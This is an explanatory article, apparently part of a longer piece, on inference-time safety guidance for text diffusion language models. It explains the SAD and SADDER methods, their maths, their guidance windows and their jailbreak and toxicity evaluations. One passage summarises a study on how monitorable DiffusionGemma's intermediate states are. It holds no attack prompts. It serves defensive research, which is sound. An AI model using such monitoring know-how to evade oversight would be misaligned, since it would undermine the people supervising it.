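# Steering text diffusion models away from unsafe outputs with a set of unsafe reference texts

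## Text diffusion models and what can go wrong in them

A text diffusion model is a language model that writes by turning noised or fully masked text into finished text over many steps. Most language models today are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends only on the tokens before it. A text diffusion model works on a whole passage at once. In the most common design, it starts from a row of blanks, predicts every blank in parallel, keeps a few of its predictions, and repeats. The idea comes from image generators, which refine visual static into a picture.

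Like other models trained on web text, text diffusion models can produce toxic or dangerous writing and can repeat private or copyrighted passages from their training data. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, by Yusuf, Jiang and Park of the University of British Columbia (May 2026), proposes a way to reduce such output without retraining the model. The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) compares the half-finished text with a stored set of unsafe texts, the reference set, and pushes the model's predictions away from them. *The Tokens Strike Back*, by Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (October 2026), introduces a successor called SADDER, which applies the correction only where the model's internal activations look unsafe. Both methods alter the probabilities from which a diffusion model picks its tokens.

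### How a masked model writes

The mathematics starts with a process that destroys text. Let t be a noise level between 0 (clean text) and 1 (nothing but masks). At level t the forward process keeps each token with probability α_t and turns it into a mask with probability 1 − α_t, independently of all the other tokens. For a single position, Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, write this as

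q(x_t | x_0) = Cat(x_t ; α_t x_0 + (1 − α_t) m)

where x_0 is the original token, x_t is what stands in its place at level t, m is the mask, and Cat means a draw from the listed probabilities. The schedule α_t falls steadily from about 1 to about 0 as t rises, and a token that has become a mask stays a mask. The simplest choice is α_t = 1 − t, under which a noise level of 0.25 hides a quarter of the text on average.

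The denoiser is the neural network that learns to restore masked text. It reads the entire partly masked text and outputs, for every position, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. LLaDA, one of the models in the SAD experiments, has a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens, so it outputs about 32 million probabilities at each step for a 256-token passage. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA in *Large Language Diffusion Models* by masking a random share of each training text and penalising the network whenever it gave the original tokens at the masked positions a low probability.

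Generation runs the process backwards, from all masks to none. Suppose the text is at noise level t and the next, cleaner level is s. A position that already shows a token keeps it. A position that still holds a mask opens with probability

(α_s − α_t) / (1 − α_t)

and its token then comes from the denoiser's probabilities for that position. The fraction follows from the schedule. At level t a share 1 − α_t of the text should be masked and at level s only 1 − α_s, so the difference has to open in between.

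A sentence of eight words makes this concrete. With α_t = 1 − t and four equal steps, the chance that a remaining mask opens is 1/4, then 1/3, then 1/2, then 1, which comes to two words per step on average. One possible run, with □ for a mask:

| Noise level | Chance that a mask opens | Text after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | – | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 → 0.75 | 1/4 | □ cat □ □ □ □ □ floor |
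| 0.75 → 0.5 | 1/3 | □ cat slept on □ □ □ floor |
| 0.5 → 0.25 | 1/2 | The cat slept on the □ □ floor |
| 0.25 → 0 | 1 | The cat slept on the warm kitchen floor |

After the first step, the sentence contains "cat" and "floor", and every later prediction has to fit those words. The last step shows a weakness of filling in several words at once. Suppose the denoiser gives "warm kitchen" and "living room" equal probability. It draws the two words independently, so half the time it will combine the first word of one phrase with the second word of the other, producing, for example, "living kitchen floor". Using more steps reduces the problem because fewer words are filled in at once, but generation takes longer.

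Samplers differ in how they choose which positions to unmask. LLaDA's sampler predicts a token for every mask at each step, then masks some of these guesses again, usually those in which the model had the least confidence. Nie and colleagues call this remasking, although it affects only guesses from the current step. In the stricter sense, remasking means turning a token kept from an earlier step back into a mask so that the model predicts it again later. Standard masked samplers do not do this, so a harmful word normally stays in the text once it has been kept, and a correction has to reach a position before the sampler unmasks it.

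In a second family, called uniform-state models, the forward process replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of masking them. The reverse process can change any token at any step, so these models can revise an early mistake, which a plain masked model cannot do.

### The models in the experiments and where the field stands

Most of the evidence on SAD and SADDER comes from three families of open masked models.

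| Model | Makers | Size and training | Versions in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM (2024) | Cornell Tech | about 110 million parameters | a checkpoint trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and one fine-tuned on Wikipedia text |
| LLaDA (2025) | Renmin University of China and Ant Group | 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens | Base, Instruct, and the preference-tuned LLaDA-1.5 |
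| Dream (2025) | University of Hong Kong and Huawei | 7 billion parameters, started from the weights of the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B | Base and Instruct |

MDLM and the Base versions only continue a text, while the Instruct versions follow requests and can refuse them. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) converted Qwen2.5 into a diffusion model by training it on only 580 billion more tokens, about a quarter as many as LLaDA was trained on.

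By late 2026, newer diffusion models had moved well past these, though autoregressive models still dominated. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA trained on 12 trillion tokens. Its instruction-tuned version averages 67.1 across seven benchmarks, against 54.5 for LLaDA, 60.2 for Dream and 77.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. In June 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model with about 25 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it writes blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes and reaches roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single H100 chip, about five times the speed of Gemma 4, the autoregressive model Google built it from.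 But it scores lower than Gemma 4, with 73.2% against 82.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 69.1% against 88.3% on the 2026 AIME mathematics contest. Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), recommends the ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most. The strongest commercial diffusion model is Inception's Mercury 3, released in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it runs at 1,068 tokens per second and performs level with or ahead of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast, cheap models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

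These systems differ from the test models in more than ability. DiffusionGemma is a uniform-state model, so the masked formulas above do not apply to it unchanged. (The SADDER experiments include two research models of this type, Duo and UDLM.) DiffusionGemma also settles about 20 tokens per pass, compared with one or two per step in the SAD experiments, where MDLM wrote 1,024 tokens in 1,000 steps and LLaDA wrote 256 in 256, or 128 in 64 in the jailbreak tests. A method that acts in the first quarter of the steps can therefore intervene 250 times with MDLM but only about three times in a 12-pass DiffusionGemma run. Whether three would be enough is an open question.

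### Why safeguards for left-to-right models do not carry over

An autoregressive model generates one token at a time, and the text before each new token is already fixed. Many safeguards depend on this. They inspect the text so far, lower the probability of a bad next token, or favour the opening words of a refusal, after which the rest of the answer tends to continue the refusal.

Partway through generation, a diffusion model's text may not have a finished beginning. Halfway through the example above, the text reads "□ cat slept on □ □ □ floor", and a classifier trained on complete sentences may judge such fragments poorly. The model fills several positions in the same step, so a safeguard cannot approve one word before the next appears. The model may also fill in the opening words last, and the text it has already written in the middle can then make an opening refusal less likely.

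Timing is the other difficulty, because the first few tokens narrow down what the passage can be about and later steps mostly supply wording that fits. In their SAD experiments, Yusuf and colleagues found that the correction worked best in roughly the first quarter of the steps and had little effect when it began later. They concluded that early steps set the direction of the text. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They measured when one particular correction works, and later corrections could also have less effect because masked models have fewer open positions left to correct. Under either explanation, a safeguard that waits for readable text will often act too late.

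Half-finished drafts can still help with oversight. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model's many parallel computations make its reasoning harder to follow. At first, they estimated that it does 28.6 times as much serial computation between readable states as Gemma 4. The figure fell to 1.1 times when they treated the intermediate states as readable, and they found the two models similarly easy to monitor.

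Diffusion models can go wrong on ordinary prompts, and researchers have also built jailbreaks specifically for these models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get harmful answers out of a model.

### Where a safeguard can act

One option is to retrain the model on examples of safe behaviour. This changes the model itself and adds no computation to each answer, but it takes computing power and labelled data, and developers have to repeat it when their definition of "unsafe" changes. Many people who run an open model also lack the means to retrain it. In the SAD paper, Yusuf and colleagues still recommend retraining in one case, when the material to avoid is comparable in size to everything the model may acceptably write. Their own method assumes that unsafe text is a small exception.

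Another option is to let the model finish and then filter the result. The SAD paper counts filtering among the techniques that do not translate directly to diffusion models, which seems too strong, because a filter that reads only finished text does not depend on the order in which the model generated the words. Its drawbacks are the extra computation and the discarded answers. In a common version, best-of-N, the model writes N complete answers and a scoring model picks the safest. With eight candidates of 32 steps each, one answer takes 256 passes through the model instead of 32, and if all eight are unsafe, there is no safe answer to pick.

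SAD and SADDER belong to a third group of methods, which act during denoising. They can change the token probabilities, alter the model's internal activations, or turn suspicious tokens back into masks. These methods don't change the model's weights, and they can influence a text early in its generation. But they have to evaluate the text while it is still incomplete, which SAD does by subtracting an estimate of what an unsafe text would contain.

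### Measures and judges

The unsafe rate is the share of outputs that a safety classifier labels unsafe. In both papers the classifier is Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that sorts text into 14 categories of hazard. The attack success rate is a narrower measure, the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge labels as having produced the requested harmful content. The judge here is the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. An answer full of insults that never gives the requested instructions could count as unsafe but not as a successful attack. One table in the SAD paper, on toxic prompts, mislabels the Llama Guard unsafe rate as "ASR" (attack success rate).

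A method could bring both figures down by ruining the text, so the papers measure quality as well. Perplexity is a rough proxy for fluency. An autoregressive model reads the output y of length L and reports how surprising each token is, given the ones before it:

PPL(y) = exp( −(1/L) Σ log p(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1}) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text, though repetitive text also scores low. The SAD paper uses GPT-2 as the scoring model, while the SADDER paper uses GPT-2-large and reports perplexity separately for harmful and benign prompts. For LLaDA, the SAD paper instead reports pseudo-perplexity, which is computed by masking one token at a time and using LLaDA itself to predict it from all the tokens on both sides. This task is much easier, so the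 values can be close to 1, and they are meaningful only when compared with the value for unguided LLaDA.

BERTScore measures how close an output is in meaning to a reference text. A language model turns every token of both texts into a vector. Precision is the average similarity between each output token and its most similar reference token. Recall is the average similarity between each reference token and its most similar output token, and the score combines the two. Both papers apply BERTScore to harmless prompts, where good guidance should change little. Their scores are not comparable with each other. For guided text from LLaDA-8B-Base, the first paper reports about 0.51 out of 1, and the second reports about 84 out of 100 with much shorter outputs. A score is informative only relative to the unguided model's score in the same experiment.

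Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. The SADDER experiments measure it with 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Another classifier, WildGuard, is used to identify refusals. The refusal rate in the SAD paper is instead the share of answers to jailbreak prompts that contain stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". A fall in this rate can be a bad sign, because many of those requests should be refused. The rate also omits refusals worded in unusual ways.

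Finally, the SADDER paper counts generator evaluations, the number of forward passes through the model needed to produce one output. The count excludes the scoring model's computation in best-of-N, so it makes that method look somewhat more efficient than it is.

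## How an unsafe part can be subtracted from a model's prediction

SAD's correction comes from an exact probability identity that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved for image generators in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, and that Yusuf and colleagues adapted to text. A model trained on many safe texts and a few unsafe ones makes predictions that blend the two. If we knew the unsafe texts' contribution to a prediction and its weight, we could subtract it and recover the prediction of a model trained only on safe texts.

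### The identity and its proof

Suppose that every text in the training data is either safe or unsafe. Take a half-finished text x_t, and let π be the probability that the finished text behind it is unsafe. E_data is the ideal model's prediction, meaning the probability of each token at each position, averaged over all the finished texts that could lie behind x_t. E_safe is the same average over the safe texts only. E_unsafe, the unsafe denoiser, is the average over the unsafe ones. Since the finished text must be one or the other,

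E_data = (1 − π) E_safe + π E_unsafe

Solving for the safe prediction gives

E_safe = (E_data − π E_unsafe) / (1 − π)

and because 1/(1 − π) equals 1 + π/(1 − π), this is the same as

E_safe = E_data + β* (E_data − E_unsafe), with β* = π / (1 − π)

The weight β* is the odds that the text is unsafe, given what the model has written so far. As an example, suppose the text reads "Slowly pour in the □" and π is 0.2, so that β* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. To keep the table short, only three words can fill the blank:

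| Token | Probability in safe texts | Probability in unsafe texts | Model's prediction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acid | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.60) = 0.10 |
| milk | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| water | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The formula returns the safe probabilities exactly. It lowers the probability of "acid" without banning the word, which also appears in chemistry lessons, and gives the difference to the other two words.

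With a weight of half β*, "acid" would keep a probability of 0.15, and some of the unsafe material would remain. With twice β*, its probability would drop to zero, so the model could no longer write the chemistry lesson, and any larger weight would make the probability negative. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a two-dimensional toy problem. Half the exact weight let samples into the unsafe region. The exact weight kept them out, and they still covered the whole safe region. Twice the exact weight also kept samples out of nearby safe areas.

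Their proof follows the same route with integrals. They write the safe denoiser as an average over the safe data, replace "safe" with "everything minus unsafe", and split the integral in two. The weight then appears in a different form:

β*(x_t) = Z_unsafe p_unsafe,t(x_t) / ( Z_safe p_safe,t(x_t) )

Here Z_unsafe and Z_safe are the shares of unsafe and safe texts in the data, and p_unsafe,t(x_t) is the probability that noising a randomly chosen unsafe text produces x_t. By Bayes' rule, these are the same odds as before. If 1% of the data is unsafe, the odds start at 1 to 99. If noising an unsafe text is 25 times as likely to produce x_t as noising a safe one, β* is 25/99, or about 0.25. The proof doesn't depend on the kind of noise, so it applies to masked words as well as blurred pixels.

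Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) had already reached the same factor by a different route in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*. They started from the distribution of images outside an unwanted class and worked out which way a sampler should move to stay in it. They compared the result with negative prompting, the common practice of pushing away from an unwanted description with a constant strength. In a one-dimensional test where they could compute π exactly, the odds weight reproduced the desired distribution, while the constant weight failed completely.

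### When the identity holds

The identity requires exact denoisers, an exact β* and a clean partition. A trained network only approximates the average over the data, and Yusuf and colleagues note that the relation is exact only for an ideal denoiser. The unsafe denoiser must average over all the unsafe texts in the data, in their proper proportions, not just over the collected examples. A clean partition means that every text is either safe or unsafe, but real writing is harder to sort. For example, the same paragraph about a poison could come from a toxicology textbook or a murder plan.

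The algebra works for any π below 1, but in practice SAD needs unsafe text to be a small exception, as it assumes. Yusuf and colleagues argue that this usually holds, since developers filter web text before training and leave only a small residue of hazardous, copyrighted or private material. When π is high, most of the prediction is unsafe material, and the formula recovers the safe prediction from the little that remains. The weight rises from 1 at π = 0.5 to 9 at π = 0.9 and 99 at π = 0.99. Estimating π as 0.98 when the true value is 0.99 would cut the weight by about half. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), a paper on image generators, criticises the odds form because small errors in π become large errors in the correction.

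A prompt can create this situation even when unsafe texts are rare in the training data. When a user asks for something harmful, the relevant π is the probability given that request, and it may be high before the model generates any text.

### Why nobody can compute the exact weight

The denominator of β* covers all the safe data. Computing it would mean calculating, at every step and for nearly every text in the training set, how likely the noising process is to turn that text into x_t. Kim and colleagues point out that image generators such as Stable Diffusion are trained on billions of images. People who download an open model often don't have its training data.

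Koulischer and colleagues avoid computing the denominator by tracking π as the image develops. They start with an assumed value and update it after each step by comparing how well the general model and a model of the unwanted class predicted that step. If the unwanted-class model predicted it better, π goes up. This method requires a second prediction at every step, a separately trained model or a negative prompt to represent the unwanted class, and several hand-set constants to keep the estimate stable.

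Kim and colleagues simplify the calculation by keeping only the numerator of β*. They replace β* with η · β(x_t), where the unsafe weight β is the average probability that noising a reference image would produce x_t, and the guidance strength η is a constant that replaces the rest of β*. The calculation then covers a few hundred or a few thousand reference images instead of billions. But β only measures how well x_t fits the unsafe examples, so a half-finished image that fits safe and unsafe data equally well can get a high β even when it is unlikely to be unsafe. SAD uses the same approximation for masked text.

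### The Safe Denoiser for images

Kim and colleagues tested their method, the Safe Denoiser, mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using adversarial prompts written to produce nude images. The reference set held 515 images that NudeNet, a nudity classifier, had given a nudity probability above 0.6. They applied the correction only in the first 22% of the noise schedule and skipped it when β fell below a threshold. They also combined it with two existing safeguards, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers images away from a list of unsafe descriptions, and SAFREE, which removes unsafe concepts from the model's numerical representation of the prompt. Their attack success rate is the share of generated images that NudeNet scores above 0.6.

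| Attack success rate (%) | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116 prompts) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 |
| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 35.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7 | 20.7 | 46.9 |

On its own, the Safe Denoiser lowered the rate on MMA-Diffusion from 96.2% to 63.3%, about as much as SAFREE did. The MMA-Diffusion prompts contain no explicit words, which gives a prompt-based safeguard little to detect, so comparison with images helps most there. Adding the method to SAFREE added about 0.02 seconds per image and hardly changed image quality on ordinary prompts. The paper gives no error bars, and results on the smaller prompt sets could partly reflect chance. On Ring-A-Bell, for example, the drop from 27.8% to 12.7% means 10 images instead of 22.

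The gains were smaller when "unsafe" included more kinds of harm. With 3,000 reference images and prompts from seven categories of harm, the Safe Denoiser lowered the average probability of an inappropriate image from 0.223 to 0.187 on its own, and from 0.153 to 0.144 when added to SAFREE. In the illegal-activity category, however, adding it to SAFREE raised the probability from 0.144 to 0.161.

An experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, shows that an approximate correction can do a lot of harm. Kim and colleagues used photographs of Chihuahuas as the reference set and asked the model for images of every class. The share of requested Chihuahuas that a classifier recognised fell from 68% to zero, but its accuracy on the other 999 classes also fell, from 76% to 14%. The main text of the paper gives only the Chihuahua figure and more modest losses in precision and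 recall, while the 14% appears in an appendix. Chihuahuas are only one class in a thousand, so the unsafe part was small enough to fit the theory, and the exact β* would have applied almost no correction to a partly generated image of a teapot. The damage must therefore come from the approximations, and probably also from the timing, since the correction ran through the middle of the process (steps 800 to 200 of 1,000) and not only at the start.

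### Sparse repellency

Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler rule, sparse repellency, in *Shielded Diffusion* (2024). They draw a sphere of radius r, called a shield, around each image that the model should avoid. At each step they look at the final image the model currently expects. If it lies outside every shield, they change nothing. If it lies inside one, they push it straight out to the edge:

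corrected prediction = E_data + Σ_n max( r / ‖E_data − x_n‖ − 1, 0 ) · (E_data − x_n)

where x_n is the n-th protected image. The formula resembles the Safe Denoiser's, with a distance cutoff in place of the odds. It makes no attempt to recover the distribution of safe images. Its own guarantee, that the final image lies outside the shields, holds only when the shields do not overlap. If two overlap and the image is heading for the middle, the two pushes cancel out.

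In the Chihuahua experiment, Kim and colleagues found that sparse repellency also removed every Chihuahua but left only 1% of the other images recognisable. They chose the radius for this comparison themselves, and a smaller radius might have left more of the other images recognisable.

### Whether the correction has to come early

Yusuf and colleagues cite this earlier work for the rule that guidance must be strong at first and then fade to avoid spoiling the output, but the exact identity does not imply this rule. At the start of generation, x_t is pure noise or a row of masks and carries no information, so π equals the share of unsafe texts in the data and β* is tiny. Koulischer and colleagues observe that the exact weight starts low and grows only once the unwanted content becomes likely.

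Kim and colleagues stopped the correction early because they found that late corrections hurt image quality. They attributed this to the estimated unsafe denoiser, which is a weighted average of stored images. Subtracting such an average disturbs the model while it is generating fine detail. On this account, limiting the correction to early steps compensates for a crude estimate. In a test on photographs of faces, however, they left the correction on throughout. Sparse repellency needs no schedule, because the push stops once the expected image has left the shields, which tends to happen before generation ends.

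Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, tried to give the early window a theoretical basis. Their method pushes each sample away from the reference images by an amount that depends on its distance from them, and they show that the Safe Denoiser's push has the same form, up to a scale factor. They then measure safety by a margin h, which is positive in the safe region and negative in the unsafe one. Write g(u) for the strength of the guidance at time u, with time running forward from noise to image. The sample reaches a safety margin of at least δ by a deadline s_c if

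e^Λ(0) h(start) + μ ∫ e^Λ(u) g(u) du ≥ δ

where the integral runs from 0 to s_c. The constant μ is the least amount by which the push points towards safety. Λ(u) adds up, from time u to the deadline, a bound on how fast the model's own movement can change the margin. It shrinks as the deadline approaches, so an early push counts for more than a late one of the same size. If the bound is 2 throughout and the deadline falls halfway, a push at the start counts e, or about 2.7, times as much as a push at the deadline.

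The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Near the boundary, the push must always point towards safety, and the model's own movement across the boundary must be slow, which Kim, Kim and Park call a strong assumption. To justify switching the guidance off, they assume that after the deadline the unguided model never moves from the safe region into the unsafe one, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The argument also concerns images that change smoothly, whereas a masked word appears in a single jump, so the theorem does not apply to SAD.

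The experiments in Safety-Guided Flow are better evidence. With its guidance added to SAFREE, the attack success rate was lowest when the guidance ran only during the first 20% or 40% of the process. This held when the total amount of guidance was kept constant, and moving a fixed-length window to later steps made the results worse. Extending the window at the same strength also made them worse, which the theorem does not explain, since extra pushing towards safety should do no harm. In a test on a model that had memorised its training images, guidance throughout lowered a measure of its closest copying from 0.437 to 0.317, and guidance that stopped early lowered it to 0.328. Stopping early gave much better images, with an FID of 32.4 against 43.1. (FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.) Safety-Guided Flow on top of SAFREE reached attack success rates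 of 5.1%, 16.4% and 42.3% on the three prompt sets in the table above, lower than the Safe Denoiser on each.

*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) also emphasizes early guidance, but does so through a factor t/(1 − t) in its correction. This factor is large when the image is mostly noise and shrinks as the image clears. The method steers images with a safety classifier instead of a reference set.

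These findings are compatible with the low starting value of the exact weight. Early in the process, a small correction can change the whole outcome, and Koulischer and colleagues also found that the sooner their guidance became active, the more the image changed. But the half-finished image then gives little sign of whether it will turn out unsafe, so an early correction will sometimes redirect outputs that would have been harmless.

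*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), from the University of Science and Technology of China, Tencent and other institutions, suggests that a more selective correction can run for longer. It criticises existing methods for using a single description of unsafe content to decide what to avoid, whether the current image is unsafe, which way to push and when to stop. Its method makes these decisions separately at each step. When the push would also remove something legitimately requested in the prompt, the method removes the overlapping part of the push or leaves the step to the existing safeguard. It can keep the correction at full strength for the first 72% of the steps before fading it out. Combined with SAFREE, it lowered the attack success rates to 2.5%, 13.7% and 16.7%, with better image quality than Safety-Guided Flow. Five doctoral students who did not know which method had made each image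 judged 13.1% of its MMA-Diffusion images unsafe, compared with 47.9% for Safety-Guided Flow.

The comparison shows that a long correction need not ruin the output, but it does not isolate timing, because the two methods also build the correction differently. Decoupled Safety Control derives its correction from the model's own predictions under different prompts, which may disturb fine detail less than an average of stored images does. Decoupled Safety Control's criticism also applies to SAD, where the same reference set determines both the direction of the correction and, through β, its strength, while a fixed window determines when it stops. SADDER adds a separate test for which positions to correct.

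## Changing the token probabilities, and at which steps

Every correction in SAD combines the model's token probabilities, a weighted mixture of the reference texts that stands in for the unsafe denoiser, and the estimated unsafe weight β̂, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the half-finished text fits the references better. The exact identity uses subtraction. Yusuf and colleagues use ratios instead, which has side effects that do not follow from the identity.

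### Ratios in place of subtraction

Take one masked position. Let p be the model's probability for a token there, u the token's share in the reference mixture, and b = η · β̂ the strength of the correction at this step. SAD replaces p with

p_new ∝ p^(1+b) / u^b

where ∝ means that a final division makes the results add up to 1. The formula multiplies each probability by (p/u)^b, which penalises tokens that are more common in the references than in the model's prediction. In logarithms it reads log p + b (log p − log u), which is the earlier correction with log-probabilities in place of probabilities.

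A vocabulary of four tokens shows the difference:

| Token | Model (p) | References (u) | Subtraction, b = 1 | Ratio, b = 1 | Subtraction, b = 2 | Ratio, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.004 |

Both versions move probability from A to B, but subtraction also gives token D zero probability at b = 1 and a negative probability at b = 2, which makes sampling impossible. Exact inputs could not produce negative probabilities, because the result would be the true safe probabilities. Yusuf and colleagues switched to ratios because their inputs are estimates and subtraction tends to reduce the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

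The ratio formula is only approximate, even when its inputs are exact. In the earlier example of "Slowly pour in the □", using the exact weight of 0.25, it gives 0.13 for "acid", 0.52 for "milk" and 0.35 for "water". The correct values are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. The formula lowers "acid" too little, and it also lowers "water", which should have risen.

Other methods use the same formula. Classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make image generators follow a prompt, raises the prediction made with the prompt to the power 1 + w and divides it by the prediction made without the prompt, raised to the power w. Some safeguards for left-to-right models subtract the log-probabilities of an "anti-expert", a second model trained on toxic text, from those of the main model. SAD uses its reference mixture in place of the anti-expert. Unlike a trained model, which gives some probability to every word,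 the mixture consists of a few hundred or a few thousand stored texts, and most of the vocabulary never occurs in them at a given position.

To avoid dividing by zero, Yusuf and colleagues spread a share of 0.0001 evenly over the whole vocabulary. LLaDA has 126,464 tokens, so a word that no reference has at a given position gets u ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose 20 of 500 references have "the" at some position, so that u = 0.04 at the first step, and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.05. It gives "lantern", which no reference has there, a probability of 0.001. Before the correction, "the" is 50 times as likely as "lantern", and at b = 0.1 it is still about 12 times as likely. At b = 1, "lantern" is about 20,000 times as likely as "the", though neither word is toxic. The paper does not discuss this effect, but its published constants imply it. This is one reason a strong correction could damage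 a text, since it pushes the model away from ordinary words that happen to appear in the references.

### Sharpening

Raising all the probabilities to the power 1 + b, which is above 1, and rescaling them makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely tokens less likely, whatever the references contain. This is the same as dividing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, by 1 + b.

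Sharpening should be strongest relative to steering where the references have nothing to contribute. In the toxicity tests, MDLM wrote 1,024 tokens, while many of the references were toxic fragments of a sentence or two. SAD pads short references to the full length and leaves the padding out of the mixture. If the longest reference has 100 tokens, the mixture is empty at the other 924 positions, and only the evenly spread share remains. Then u is the same for every token, the final rescaling cancels it, and the formula becomes

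p_new ∝ p^(1+b)

The published formulas imply that the correction would only sharpen the token probabilities at positions that no reference reaches. Yusuf and colleagues do not state what happens at these positions, and an implementation that skipped them would not have this effect.

The effect could be large at the first step, when every position is masked and all the references fit equally well. β̂ is then close to 1, so b is close to η. With η = 1, the value for MDLM in the main toxicity test, the temperature at an empty position would start at half its normal value, and the probability of a token like A in the table above would rise from 0.50 to 0.68. With η = 10, the value for LLaDA, that probability would rise above 0.99, and the model would almost always select the most likely token.

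Some results fit this account. In a test on 100 toxic prompts with η = 0.5, SAD lowered MDLM's perplexity from 49.0 to 34.6. Sharpening directly makes text more predictable, though avoiding toxic text might also do so a little. SAD also reduced MDLM's unsafe rate by similar amounts, between 5.0 and 5.8 points, with each of the three toxic reference collections, as expected if part of the effect did not depend on the references. But the collections may resemble one another, and the reductions varied more with LLaDA.

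In later experiments, which Yusuf and colleagues report in the SADDER paper, full SAD instead raised perplexity on toxic prompts, from 21.1 to 29.3 for LLaDA and from 18.3 to 26.0 for Dream. Those outputs were only 32 tokens long, so the references probably covered most or all positions, and the push away from ordinary words could have outweighed any sharpening.

To separate the two effects, one could run SAD with harmless reference texts, or run the unguided model at a lower temperature, and measure how far the unsafe rate falls. Neither paper includes such a test. The random controls in the SADDER experiments apply the correction at randomly chosen positions, so they test the choice of positions rather than the effect of the references' content. It is therefore unknown how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from that content. The doubt is weaker for the jailbreak tests, where the references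 were model-written answers and the outputs had only 128 tokens.

### The algorithm

Before generation, the user chooses N unsafe texts and cuts or pads each one to the length of the output. SAD stores them without their original prompts, so the same set serves every prompt, including attacks that nobody has anticipated. The user's prompt stays fixed throughout, and SAD changes only the text that follows it. Each denoising step then runs as follows:

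1. The model reads the half-finished text and predicts a probability for every token at every position.
2. SAD scores each reference by comparing it with the half-finished text token by token, at the same positions, and averaging over the reference's tokens. The scores determine each reference's weight in the mixture and the value of β̂.
3. If the step lies inside the guidance window, SAD sets b = η · β̂. Otherwise it sets b = 0, which leaves the prediction as it was.
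4. SAD applies the ratio formula at every masked position, with the same b for all of them.
5. The model's usual sampler takes the corrected probabilities, fills in some of the masks, and passes the text on to the next step.

Only the first step uses the neural network, and no step requires gradients or a second trained model. In the last step, the correction can affect the order in which words are written as well as which words are chosen. LLaDA and Dream keep the guesses with the highest confidence, and SAD changes the probabilities used to calculate that confidence. A position may therefore be filled in sooner if its probabilities have been sharpened.

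The public code from ParkLabML also has an optional gate that suppresses the correction when a prompt already seems to lead to safe text. Yusuf and colleagues left this gate off in their reported experiments unless they stated otherwise.

### The guidance window

The main settings for the toxicity tests apply the correction in the first quarter of the steps, counting down from 1,000 to 750 for MDLM and from 256 to 192 for LLaDA. The jailbreak tests apply it for a slightly larger share of the steps, from 64 to 46. In their sweeps, Yusuf and colleagues found that longer windows lowered text quality without making the output safer.

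They explain the weak effect of late windows by saying that early steps set the direction of the text. The way SAD calculates β̂ offers a simpler explanation. Each word the model fills in will usually differ from the word at the same position in a given reference, and each mismatch lowers β̂ sharply. Suppose LLaDA has filled a quarter of the positions covered by the references, and none of the words match. Under the SAD paper's scoring formula, β̂ has then dropped from about 1 to about 0.03. If there are still no matches halfway through, it is about 0.001. With η = 10, b would fall from 10 at the start to 0.3 after the first quarter and about 0.01 at the halfway point. A late window does little because the correction has almost vanished by then, even if the text could still be changed.

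When a text turns out to be unsafe, the exact weight starts low and rises as the text takes shape, whereas SAD's estimate starts at its maximum and falls unless the text repeats a reference word for word in the same place.

The experiments on memorised text show that the first quarter is not always decisive. Yusuf and colleagues used an MDLM fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles and measured how much of a training passage it reproduced. Without guidance the overlap was 18.6%. With η = 128 and 1,000 references, they obtained the following results:

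| Part of the process with guidance | Overlap with the training text |
|---|---|
| First half | 16.9% |
| First three quarters | 16.1% |
| Second quarter only | 17.0% |
| Second and third quarters | 16.1% |

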